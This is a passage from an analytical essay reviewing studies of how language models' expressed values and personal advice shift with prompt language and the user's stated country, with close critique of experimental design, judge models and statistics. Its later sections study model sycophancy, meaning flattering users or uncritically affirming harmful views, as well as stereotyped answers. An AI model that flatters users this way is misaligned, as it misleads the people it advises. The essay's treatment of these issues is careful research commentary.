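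Country and language also overlap only partly. Arabic speakers live in many countries, and an engineer in Mumbai may well write to Claude in English. The gap between Hindi and English therefore partly reflects differences between Indians who write in Hindi and those who write in English. Anthropic plans to study other influences next, including geographic region, age and profession. If Anthropic can tell where conversations come from, comparing English conversations from India and the United States would be a useful first step, although users in the two countries would still differ in other ways.

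Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because people who chose Opus 4.7 may differ from those who used Sonnet 4.6. The same controls have to account for any difference.

Other work has assigned the prompt language. In March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* tested Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two of the models in Anthropic's grid, along with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The author translated the prompts and asked each model to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, with 20 samples per cell. The scores changed with the language, and Arabic prompts moved the models in broadly similar directions. Because the experiment had no users, differences between users cannot explain these changes.

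The same post warns that its translations are imperfect and that it covers only a few topics and four languages. It also measures something quite different from Anthropic's axes. A model that rates abortion differently in Arabic won't necessarily respond more warmly to a business plan in Arabic. The experiment therefore makes a language effect on Claude's warmth more plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

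In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) turned 55 World Values Survey questions into requests for advice and found that adding cultural context for twelve countries barely changed Claude Sonnet's answers. If the same held for warmth, the differences Anthropic found would be unlikely to come from Claude guessing the user's country. But the survey questions cover topics such as religion and family rather than tone, and a model could keep its position on divorce while explaining it more gently to some users.

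### Causes and desirability

Anthropic says it does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences between languages. One possibility is that training Claude to express consistent values works better in languages with more data. Another is that the kind of text available differs between languages. For example, if professional writing makes up an unusually large share of the data in one language, Claude may pick up the values of that writing. Neither explanation is specific to a national culture, and the first does not involve culture at all.

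Anthropic also doesn't know how much variation between languages is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may match its intended behaviour better in some languages and so serve speakers of those languages better. Claude's constitution names core values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic proposes asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then comparing the answers with the values Claude expressed.

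The distinction between tone and substance seems important here. Few people would object if Claude used more polite phrasing in Hindi because Hindi speakers expect it. But the rigor end of the Warmth–Rigor axis also includes correcting details and asking for evidence. A founder who writes in Hindi and isn't told about a mistake in the budget has received worse help, even if the conversation was pleasant. A single position on the axis doesn't show whether Claude changed only its phrasing or also corrected fewer mistakes.

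### The randomised cells that would complete the picture

An experimenter could translate one request and randomly assign both the language and the stated country, as Jeripity Venkata did with personal dilemmas for Claude, GPT and Gemini. The extra warmth in Hindi would then show a different pattern depending on its cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the difference between the Hindi and Russian versions of a request.

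| Source of the extra warmth in Hindi | No country stated | "I am from India" in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| Users who write in Hindi ask differently | Disappears | Disappears |
| Claude guesses that the user is Indian | Remains | Disappears |
| Claude learned a warmer style in Hindi | Remains | Remains |
| The labeller mistakes polite Hindi for warmth | Remains | Remains |

A fuller design would also need mismatched cells, such as a Hindi request from someone who says they are from Russia. Crossing four languages (English, Hindi, Arabic and Russian) with five country conditions (the United States, India, Egypt, Russia and none) for each of the three Claude models would make sixty cells, as many as in Anthropic's grid.

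The last two rows of the table predict the same results, so the experiment would need a measure that depends less on tone. The business plan could contain a deliberate error, such as a budget that leaves out wages. The experimenter would then count how often Claude points it out in each cell.

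## Survey questions for eleven countries with and without a stated culture

Survey questions suit a design that varies both prompt language and stated country, because the answers are numeric and can be compared with existing answers from people in many countries. Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn used them in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They gave ten models 63 items in eleven languages. Of the items, 24 came from Hofstede's VSM and 39 from the WVS.

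The researchers tested the models in November and December 2024 and again for three days in April 2025, so the models are older than the publication date suggests. They were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered every version of every question twelve times, six with the standing instruction "you are a helpful assistant" and six without, for a total of 332,640 responses.

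### Four wordings and the cells they fill

Each country had one language, such as Hindi for India, Persian for Iran and English for the United States. The four versions of a question differed in their language and in a sentence about who should answer. For Japan, they were:

| Variant | Prompt language | Sentence about who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| No perspective | Japanese | None |
| General human | Japanese | "Reply from the perspective of a human" |
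| Native-language cultural | Japanese | "Reply from the perspective of a Japanese person" |
| English cultural | English | "Reply from the perspective of a Japanese person" |

In the Japanese prompts, these sentences were also in Japanese. Every prompt ended by asking for a number on the scale without an explanation.

The version with no perspective also lacks an opening that the other three share. They begin with "I know you are an AI without personal preferences or experiences" and ask the model not to repeat this. The researchers left the opening out to keep the no-perspective version neutral. Using that version as the baseline for a cultural prompt would therefore mix the effect of the culture with the effect of the opening.

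This version of the prompt also produced erratic answers, because the models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 replied either that it was very important or that it was not at all important, since an AI doesn't need any. GPT-4 gave a usable number for only 55% of these prompts. The researchers used this version only to count valid replies and took the general-human prompt as their baseline. That prompt differs from a culture prompt in one phrase, such as "a human" instead of "a Japanese person".

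The general-human prompt and the two cultural prompts are all persona instructions, so the study measures how a model portrays people rather than how it treats a user.

Because the researchers also ran the general-human prompt in English, the study contains all four cells of the basic design:

| | No culture stated | Culture stated |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | General human, in English | English cultural |
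| Native-language prompt | General human, in that language | Native-language cultural |

The researchers report the top-left cell as the result for the United States, but it can also serve as the common baseline for the other ten countries. The two rows are the same for the United States because its native language is English.

Language and country always match in this study, except when an English prompt states a non-American culture. No Hindi prompt, for example, asks for a German person's answer, so the experiment can show how Hindi changes an Indian persona's answers, but not whether it would shift a German persona's answers towards Indian ones.

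### How far each cue moved the answers

For each question, the researchers calculated the coefficient of variation of a model's average answers across the eleven countries. They then correlated the model's country averages with those of human respondents. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of averages rose and fell exactly in line, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

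| Average over ten models | Language only | Culture stated in English | Native language and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between countries, WVS items | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Variation between countries, VSM items | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with people, six VSM dimensions | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with people, 23 WVS items | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Changing the language moved answers about as much as stating a culture did, and on the VSM it moved them more. For comparison, human averages on the WVS items varied by 0.21. The study didn't reword its questions within a language. But the shifts it measured are well above the 0.093 that *Knowing But Not Doing* found between rewordings, with other models and questions, so sensitivity to phrasing probably doesn't explain most of the movement.

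But the shifts caused by language had little to do with how people in those countries differ. One VSM item says that a manager can be good without having a precise answer to every question, and another says that persistent effort is the surest way to results. When only the prompt language changed, the variation between countries was almost 0.5 on both items. When English prompts stated the cultures, it fell to 0.11 and 0.15. Differences in translation, or confusion about which end of the scale meant agreement, seem more likely explanations than a cultural difference that appears only when the prompt doesn't mention culture.

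The averages in the table also hide differences between models. When only the prompt language varied, GPT-4o's individualism scores correlated 0.79 with Hofstede's country scores, while Mistral's correlated −0.31. When English prompts stated the culture, the correlations for all ten models were between 0.58 and 0.89. With only eleven countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and the researchers report no significance tests.

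The next table shows these effects in the answers themselves. On the individualism scale, 0 is the midpoint and higher scores are more individualist. Religion is rated from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). For Egypt, the cultural prompts specified an Arab person.

| Measure and country | English, no culture | Native language, no culture | English, culture stated | Native language, culture stated | Survey respondents |
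|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism, India | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Not comparable |
| Individualism, China | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.06 | Not comparable |
| Religion, India | 2.79 | 2.70 | 1.27 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| Religion, China | 2.79 | 3.43 | 3.29 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| Religion, Egypt | 2.79 | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Religion, Russia | 2.79 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 3.02 | 2.46 |

Prompting in Hindi alone changed almost nothing on either measure. Stating that the person was Indian had a large effect, which was larger in English than in Hindi. These results fit a response to the explicit cultural cue much better than a response to associations with the language, at least for these two measures and these models.

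The effects of language and persona were clearly sub-additive in China's religion ratings. The Chinese language alone raised the rating by 0.64 and the Chinese persona alone by 0.50, but together they raised it by only 0.53. Either cue alone brought the answer close to that of Chinese respondents. For Russia, the persona made religion more important in the model's answers, but the language made it less important, and so did the two combined.

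The limits of a rating scale can create an interaction between language and culture, as they did for Egypt. Arabic lowered the religion rating by 0.90 and the Arab persona lowered it by 1.71, so adding the two effects would predict a rating of 0.18. The scale starts at 1, so an interaction was inevitable, whatever the models had learned about religion in Arab countries. The religion averages also cover slightly different sets of models, because GPT-4 gave no valid answer in five of the languages when the prompt stated no culture.

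### Why two cues did no better than one

The central result of *LLMs and Cultural Values* is that a native-language prompt with a stated culture was no more effective than an English prompt with the same culture. It did worse when compared question by question, where adding the native language reduced the correlation with people's answers from 0.53 to 0.28 on the VSM dimensions and from 0.44 to 0.38 on the WVS items.

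The researchers also measured alignment for each country by correlating a model's answers to all 23 WVS items with the average answers in that country. The correlation shows whether the model gives high ratings to the same items as people there do. It also makes the full four-cell calculation possible, because the English general-human answers can be compared with each country in turn.

| Average correlation with the target country | No culture stated | Culture stated |
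|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Native-language prompt | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The native language alone improved alignment by 0.08, and the stated culture alone improved it by 0.16. Alignment with both was 0.57, below the 0.63 expected if the two improvements added up. The interaction is (0.57 − 0.55) − (0.47 − 0.39) = −0.06, or −0.07 without the United States, where the language never changes.

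The 0.02 gap between the two cultural prompts is too small to matter. For the United States, the two prompts are the same English text, yet they scored 0.86 and 0.87.

A correlation can't exceed 1, so improvements might fail to add up simply because there is little room left. That could explain a small interaction of −0.07 for the Netherlands, where the English baseline was already 0.81. But the largest interactions come from countries with plenty of room:

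| Correlation with the target country | English, no culture | Native language, no culture | English, culture stated | Native language, culture stated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 | −0.09 |

For the other five countries, the interaction was between −0.04 and +0.03.

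A more likely reason is that the two cues overlap, since a prompt in Persian already suggests that the user is Iranian. Jeripity Venkata's experiment on personal dilemmas found a similar pattern in advice, with the combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. But if overlap were the only cause, the native-language cultural prompt would do as well as the better of the two single cues. For Egypt it did worse than the English cultural prompt, so Arabic must also have introduced something that did not match Egyptian opinion.

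The researchers suggest that models can better access comparative knowledge about cultures in English. That is plausible, since a lot of writing that compares nations is in English, but they didn't test it. But for India, China and Turkey, the native-language cultural prompt matched respondents better than the English one by at least 0.10. The paper also notes that an earlier study of ChatGPT by Cao and colleagues (2023) found the native-language version better overall.

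Stating a culture can also bring out stereotypes that move a model's answers further from those of the people it is supposed to represent. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as one of the five most important qualities to teach children, the lowest share in the eleven countries. The models chose it in 51% of answers to Japanese general-human prompts, 72% when the Japanese prompt named a Japanese person, and 73% when an English prompt did. Gemini also gave a stereotyped answer when it had to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, choosing to organise bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields.

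### When a translation asks a different question

A language effect can also come from how the questionnaire is translated. One WVS question is whether "having casual sex" can be justified. In the German version, translated back into English, the phrase is "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships". In the Arabic version, it is sex outside a formal, marital relationship. The German wording describes more specific and perhaps less sympathetic behaviour, while the Arabic wording would include an unmarried couple who have been together for ten years.

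The researchers used the official World Values Survey (WVS) versions of the questions, had native speakers correct the machine-translated parts, and reused the same phrases for the scales and instructions. They did not change the official wording of the questions, so differences in that wording between languages remained in the prompts.

If a model approves less of casual sex in German than in English, the reason may be that the German question is narrower. Translation differences are less likely to distort the effect of stating a culture, since both prompts in that comparison use the same translation. They also don't distort the interaction between language and stated culture if the wording shifts answers equally with and without a stated culture.

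The human data have the same problem. German respondents rated sex before marriage at 8.52 out of 10 and casual sex at 4.57. Dutch respondents rated them at 8.83 and 7.18. Some of the much larger drop among Germans may well come from the German wording.

If respondents read the official translation, a native-language prompt should have an advantage in the alignment scores, because it gives the model the same wording that respondents saw. The English cultural prompts did as well or better without this advantage, which makes the central result more striking.

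### The countries the models stayed close to

Whatever the prompt, the models' answers resembled those of the same four countries. With general-human prompts, averaged over all languages, the models' answers correlated 0.75 with Germany's, 0.73 with the United States', 0.71 with the Netherlands' and 0.68 with Japan's. The next highest correlation was with Brazil at 0.35, and the lowest was with India at 0.10. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and the French model Mistral showed the same pattern as the American models.

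Japanese respondents' answers to these 23 questions correlate strongly with those from the other three countries, even though Japan seems out of place in this group. A model that resembles Germans and Americans on these topics will therefore also tend to resemble the Japanese.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier found a similar default in five models, which were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It used only English prompts, however, and noted that the language might explain the result. English prompting is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the default also appears in Chinese, Hindi and Turkish in the eleven-language results.

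Stating a culture weakened the default but did not remove it. When English prompts asked the models to answer as an Indian person, their answers correlated 0.72 with Americans' answers, 0.67 with Germans' and only 0.20 with Indians'. The Arab persona was the main exception. Its answers in English correlated 0.47 with Americans' answers and 0.17 with Dutch people's. But they were closer to the answers of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than to those of Egyptians (0.48), so the models seem to have produced a general picture of the Middle East.

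A model that is close to the Netherlands on these correlations puts the items in a similar order to Dutch respondents, with similar relative gaps. The correlations don't measure differences in the overall level of the ratings, so a model could rate every behaviour two points more acceptable than Dutch people do and still correlate perfectly with them.

### A stable stance or a habit of choosing the middle

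Answers that stay the same across languages and stated cultures may reflect a stable stance, or the model may be avoiding controversy by choosing the middle of the scale. The second explanation may apply here, because 23 of the 63 items had average answers close to the midpoint. If so, those answers wouldn't show what the model's views on the topics are.

Items with no middle option are a good test. One asks whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first. The models chose the environment in 98% of answers, while more than half of respondents in Egypt, Japan, the United States and Russia chose the economy. Another asks for up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The models picked tolerance and respect in 92% of answers, compared with 64% of people, and religious faith in 5%, compared with 28% of people. The models may have picked faith slightly less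 often because it comes near the end of the list and the researchers never changed the order. But determination is also in the second half of the list, and the models picked it in 74% of answers.

Results are more mixed for scales with a midpoint. The table lists the lowest and highest country averages over the three versions with a perspective.

| Item and scale | Survey respondents | Models | Models' overall average |
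|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of religion (1 to 4) | 1.03 to 3.26 | 1.40 to 3.34 | 2.50 |
| Homosexuality justifiable (1 to 10) | 1.60 to 9.03 | 6.41 to 9.98 | 8.71 |
| Abortion justifiable (1 to 10) | 2.06 to 7.64 | 4.73 to 6.59 | 5.59 |

The models rated religion as very important for Arabs and unimportant for the Chinese. These ratings cancel out, so the religion average falls exactly on the midpoint. An average near the midpoint therefore doesn't prove that a model is neutral.

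VSM dimension scores are even less informative about this. The individualism formula takes the ratings for four features of an ideal job, where 1 is the most important:

35 × (job security − time for private life) + 25 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work) + a constant

A model that rates all four features the same, whether essential or unimportant, scores zero before the constant is added. The researchers set the constant to zero, so most of their "neutral" dimension scores could come from models that rated every feature as important.

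The ratings of homosexuality come closest to a stable stance. Respondents in Iran averaged 1.60, but the models averaged 7.75 for Iran. Safety training may be part of the reason, since a model trained to avoid demeaning people may refuse to give a low rating even in character. Claude 3.5 Haiku once declined to answer the question in Dutch on the grounds that a sexual orientation is not an act that needs justifying. The position persists when the language and the persona change, but it concerns only one topic, and Hindi or Arabic prompts could still lower the rating somewhat.

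The answers on abortion are hard to interpret. The models stayed within about a point of the midpoint for every country, while human averages covered more than half the scale. This item had the lowest rate of valid replies, 76% with the general-human prompt, so reluctance to take a position probably explains some of the pattern. But a person who thinks abortion is justified in some situations and not in others would also choose a number near the middle.

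Asking about specific situations would help, such as a pregnancy that threatens the mother's life and one that would interrupt a career. A model with a considered moderate position should rate these quite differently, while one that habitually chooses the middle should rate both at about 5. Reversing the scale would not help, because the midpoint stays where it is.

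## Advice on personal dilemmas for users from ten countries

In the survey experiments, models had to choose a number, usually in the role of another person. People who tell a chatbot where they come from more often want help with a problem of their own. In a study released in April 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested such requests by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas.

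In one dilemma, a woman has been married for six months, and her husband now expects her to leave the career she spent years building and run the household. He says a working wife creates tension, and both families support him. She doesn't want to give up her career and asks what she should do. Other dilemmas involve a degree that the student's parents chose, a manager's bad decision, an arranged marriage, therapy that a family finds shameful, and a relative who is harming other people.

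### Cells and countries

The ten countries were Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Venkata either left the country out or added a sentence such as "I am from India" just before the final question. The added sentence describes the user rather than assigning the model a persona. He translated the dilemmas with Google Translate.

| Number of responses | No country stated | Country stated |
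|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 30 | 270 |
| Native-language prompt | 270 | 270 |

An English prompt with no stated country is the same for every country, so each model answered the ten dilemmas only once in that form. Venkata listed these 30 responses under the United States, which has no other cells, so no prompt says "I am from the United States". The other nine countries each have 30 responses in each of the three remaining cells, bringing the total to 840. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word and so give nearly the same answer each time.

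### How two models scored the advice

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Venkata averaged their ratings. Advice to keep the job whatever the family thinks would presumably score near 5, and advice to give it up for the sake of harmony near 1.

The judges' very short instructions included the user's country and the response, but not the dilemma it answered. The judges also had to rate autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation, though the instructions defined only the scale from collectivist to individualist. A 2 for family orientation could therefore mean advice that favours the family or advice that neglects it, a problem the main score doesn't have. Venkata interprets the family scores inconsistently, describing their average of 2.77 as collectivist in a heading but writing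 below it that the models push users away from family duty.

The two judges' main scores correlated at r = 0.575, so the ratings of one account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Random disagreement between judges mostly averages out over many responses, although it makes small effects harder to detect. Averaging would not remove a bias that both judges share, and Venkata acknowledges that their training may have given them the same individualist lean as the models they scored. He recommends adding native speakers as raters.

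The correlation also pools all the languages, so it can't show whether the judges were less reliable in Hindi than in German. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of studies that use model judges, describes several others that either pooled their reliability figures across languages or never checked the judge in the language concerned. Reliability can vary by language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave model judges the same material in several languages and found that their judgments were inconsistent, and much more so in languages with little training data.

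### The contrasts from the overall averages

| Average score | No country stated | Country stated | Stated-culture effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 4.23 | 3.71 | −0.52 |
| Native-language prompt | 3.94 | 3.74 | −0.20 |
| Language effect | −0.29 | +0.03 | |

Stating the user's country and writing in the native language each made the advice more collectivist on their own. Together they lowered the score by 0.49, less than the 0.81 expected if their effects added up. On average, switching to the native language changed the score by −0.29 when the prompt didn't state the country and by almost nothing (0.03) when it did, so the interaction is 0.03 − (−0.29) = +0.32.

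One would expect this pattern if the language worked mainly as a hint about where the user lives. The scale's lower limit can't explain it, because all four averages are far above the minimum score of 1. But the averages combine nine countries with quite different results, so the next table gives the averages for each country. In that table, the language effects without a stated country are all measured against the English baseline of 4.23.

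| Country | Native language, no country | Native language, country stated | English, country stated | Language effect, no country | Language effect, country stated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | −1.08 | −0.12 | +0.96 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.33 | +0.13 | +0.46 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | −0.13 | +0.25 | +0.38 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.36 |
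| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | −0.28 | 0.00 | +0.28 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.12 |

India strongly influences the results. Without it, the average language effect with no country stated shrinks from −0.29 to −0.20, and the interaction from +0.32 to about +0.25. Hindi and the statement about India were almost interchangeable as cues. Hindi alone lowered the score by 1.08, the statement alone by 1.18, and both together by 1.30.

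In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by contrast, switching only the prompt language to Hindi barely changed the ratings for individualism or religion. The prompts told those older models to reply as "a human", which gave them little reason to infer who was writing, whereas a request for advice makes the user's circumstances relevant.

Japan fits less well than India with the explanation that models guess the user's country from the prompt's language. Nearly everyone who writes in Japanese has a close connection to Japan, so a Japanese prompt identifies the country about as reliably as a sentence naming it. But Japanese alone lowered the score by 0.33, while naming Japan in an English prompt lowered it by 0.73. The models may respond less to a country they have to infer, or the Japanese language may itself raise the score. Thirty responses per cell are too few to tell which.

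The scores also give some evidence that the models have a stable stance. Of the study's 28 averages (the English baseline and the 27 in the table), only the one for Hindi with India stated is below the midpoint of 3. By these judges' scores, the models leaned towards the individual in almost every condition.

### A noise check from Nigeria

Venkata used English as Nigeria's native language, so some cells contain identical prompts. The two cells that state Nigeria as the user's country scored 3.77 and 3.78. The cell with no stated country scored 4.17, and the English baseline, which has the same text, scored 4.23. Repeating a prompt therefore changed the average score of 30 responses by at most 0.06.

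This is a minimum for the study's noise. At temperature 0, a model nearly repeats itself, so the check misses changes that different wording or dilemmas would produce. It also combines three models, whose changes could cancel out. When a country is stated, the overall language effect of +0.03 is within even this minimum.

Nigeria also provides the cleanest measure of the stated-culture effect. The prompts with and without the stated country were in the same language, the judges' instructions named the same country for both, and the condition with the stated country appeared twice with identical prompts. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by about 0.40, several times the difference between the two identical conditions.

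### Three models behind one average

The language effect of +0.03 does not show the differences between the models. The left half of the next table gives the effects relative to the English baseline as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals. The right half compares the native language with English when both prompts state the country.

| Model | Native language alone, d | Country stated in English, d | Native minus English, country stated | p |
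|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.55 (−1.35 to 0.13) | −0.144 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) | −0.61 (−1.28 to −0.06) | +0.094 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) | −1.21 (−1.86 to −0.72) | +0.139 | 0.034 |

Venkata concludes that Claude's answers become more collectivist in the user's native language, Gemini's become more individualist, and GPT-5.4's depend on the stated country rather than the language. His p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the two answers to each dilemma for each country, ranks their differences by size, and checks whether positive or negative differences dominate.

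Running three such tests at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. Claude's p-value of 0.017 is just above that threshold, and Gemini's 0.034 is well above it. Venkata applied the correction to his main finding, that each model leans individualist, but not to these tests.

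The p-values are probably too low as well. Each model has 90 pairs, but they come from only ten dilemmas and nine countries, so one badly translated dilemma or one unusual country affects several pairs at once. Ten of the 90 pairs are also from Nigeria, where the prompt language never changes.

The effects are small. Each score is the average of two whole-number ratings, so it moves in half-point steps. Claude's −0.144 is a net drop of 13 points over 90 pairs, or 26 more half-point steps down than up.

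The evidence that Claude and Gemini differ is stronger than the evidence for an effect in either model alone. Their effects are 0.28 points apart, which is about three standard errors by a rough calculation from the p-values. A difference that large would remain significant after the correction, though the calculation still treats the 90 pairs as independent. Venkata did not test the difference directly.

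The claim about GPT-5.4 is weaker. The model's effect of +0.094 is in the same direction as Gemini's and two-thirds as large. With a p-value of 0.097, the test didn't detect an effect, but it doesn't rule one out. These results don't show that GPT-5.4 handles language differently from Gemini.

When the prompt named no country, the native language made Gemini's advice more collectivist, and by more than it did for the other two models. Gemini's advice was more individualist in the native language than in English only when both prompts named the country. In other words, naming the country had less effect on Gemini in the native language than in English. It is therefore also misleading to say that Gemini treats the native language as a sign of individualism.

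The intervals on the left side of the table are wide because the baseline is small. Each model gave only ten responses to an English prompt with no country, and every effect in those columns depends on them. Both intervals for Claude include zero. Venkata calls all three stated-culture effects large, but only Gemini's meets the usual standard of 0.8.

A better analysis would subtract each dilemma's English score from its other scores. Some dilemmas get much more individualist advice than others, and this subtraction would remove that variation. Adding more unlabelled English dilemmas, or several rewordings of the existing ten, would also help.

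### What the judges knew about the user

The judges' instructions named the user's country even when the prompt hadn't. A judge might read the same advice as more collectivist after learning that it was for someone in India, or might compare it with the advice Indians usually hear and rate it as more individualist. So a difference between two scores could come from the judge rather than from the model that gave the advice.

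This bias largely cancels out when Venkata compares Hindi with English prompts that both stated India, or Hindi prompts with and without the country, because the judges' instructions listed India each time. It doesn't cancel in comparisons with the English baseline, where the instructions listed the United States. The language effect of −0.29 is one of these comparisons, so the bias can also affect the interaction of +0.32.

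Identical English prompts scored 4.23 when the listed country was the United States and 4.17 when it was Nigeria. If knowing the country strongly influenced the judges, the gap should have been larger. But this compares the United States only with Nigeria, and the judges may well have firmer expectations about India or Japan.

Venkata released all 840 responses and scores, so a researcher could easily check this by translating the responses into English, removing references to the country and having the judges score them again without telling them the country.

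### Formal register and machine translation

Venkata responds to the concern that formal Hindi only sounds more collectivist by noting that English prompts naming a country also lowered the scores, which Hindi register can't explain. This shows that naming a country affects the scores, but register may still have an effect when the prompt is in Hindi.

Hindi lowered the score by 1.08 when the prompt didn't state the country and by 0.12 when it included the sentence about India. If formal Hindi lowered every score by the same amount, that effect would be present in both cases, so it could explain only about a tenth of the 1.08 drop. The same limit applies to a fixed translation error, provided the error shifts both Hindi cells equally.

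A shared translation problem also can't easily explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions, because both received the same translated prompts and had the same judges. But they may have reacted differently to the same awkward phrase. Venkata notes that "family obligation" has connotations in Hindi that a direct translation doesn't fully preserve, and he claims only that the versions describe the same dilemma. He didn't have the prompts professionally translated or check them by translating them back into English.

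### Sycophancy or good advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Venkata calls GPT-5.4's behaviour "sycophancy to stated identity" because its advice depends on where users say they come from rather than the language they write in. He adds that anyone can exploit this by claiming to be from another country.

His test for sycophancy doesn't measure it very well. He labels a model sycophantic when it gives similar advice in English and the user's native language once the country is stated. A model that ignored both language and country would also meet this condition. Gemini's advice changed more with the stated country than GPT-5.4's did, but he doesn't label Gemini sycophantic because its advice also changed with language. And if the language reveals nothing more about the user, a good adviser should ignore it.

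Sycophancy also requires a view to affirm, and "I am from India" doesn't state one. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in personal advice, notes that requests for advice often contain no explicit belief for the model to agree with. It warns of uncritical affirmation, where a model reinforces harmful beliefs or behaviour by endorsing the user's view of a situation.

In most of Venkata's dilemmas, the user already leans towards the individualist choice. The wife wants to keep her job, the student wants to leave the degree, and the patient thinks the doctor is wrong. The most flattering advice would therefore usually be individualist. When the models' advice became more collectivist after the user's country was stated, it moved away from what the user seemed to want.

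The same feature of the dilemmas makes the high scores hard to interpret, because a score of 4.23 could reflect either individualist values or a habit of siding with the user. Venkata says he framed the dilemmas symmetrically, but the families never argue for the individualist option. New versions could reverse the roles. For example, a woman might want to leave her job to run the household while her husband and parents urge her to keep it. A model that favours individual careers would side with the family, while one that favours the user would tell her to leave the job.

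Agreement with users may also vary by language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested three models and found that the prompt language affected how often they agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Claude's answers depended most on the language, with a Cramér's V of about 0.35 (0 means no association and 1 a complete one). The study also suggests that efforts to reduce sycophancy work better in English and other languages with plenty of data. In Venkata's dilemmas, a model that agreed with users more readily in their native language would appear more individualist in that language, as Gemini did once the country was stated.

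Other evidence suggests that a user's identity alone often isn't enough to make models mirror the user's opinions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested two models for what it calls perspective sycophancy, where answers reflect the user's viewpoint. The user's demographics had no significant effect. The models became more sycophantic when earlier conversations let them infer the user's political views accurately.

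*Poli-Bias* (2026) asked models about international conflicts. Stating the user's nationality changed the answers considerably but moved them only slightly towards the user's country, and this net shift was significant for only one model, Qwen3.5-397B. Comparisons with a neutral persona showed changes of about the same size, so part of the difference may come from adding any personal detail.

Venkata's experiment has no control for the added sentence, so some of the effect of "I am from India" could come from having any extra sentence just before the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because naming Germany in English raised the score by 0.17 while naming India lowered it by 1.18. The experiment also lacks a prompt with "I am from the United States", which would be a useful test. If models already assume that an English speaker is American, adding that sentence should change the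 score very little.

It would also help to include a mismatched identity, such as a Hindi prompt with Germany as the user's stated country. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses mismatched profiles to study sycophancy. The researchers give a model the same question with no user profile, with the profile that fits the question, or with someone else's. If the wrong profile has the same effect as the right one, any description of a person is enough to produce that effect.

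Advice can reasonably depend on the country, because the wife's legal rights, her chances of finding another job later and the social consequences of a divorce all differ between countries. An adviser who ignored these differences would be less useful and no more honest.

Knowing a user's country helps an adviser understand her surroundings more than her own values. A woman in India who asks whether she must give up her career may be asking because she disagrees with her family. A model that answers as if she held the average Indian view replaces what she has said about herself with a stereotype.

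It would therefore matter whether the models changed their recommendation or only their suggestions for carrying it out. For example, a model might tell an American wife to keep her job and set a firm boundary, and an Indian wife to keep her job and ask a respected aunt to speak to the family. The second answer would probably get a lower score even though both recommend keeping the job. Recording each response's recommendation separately would show how often the recommendation changed with the user's country.

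### Japan and the survey benchmark

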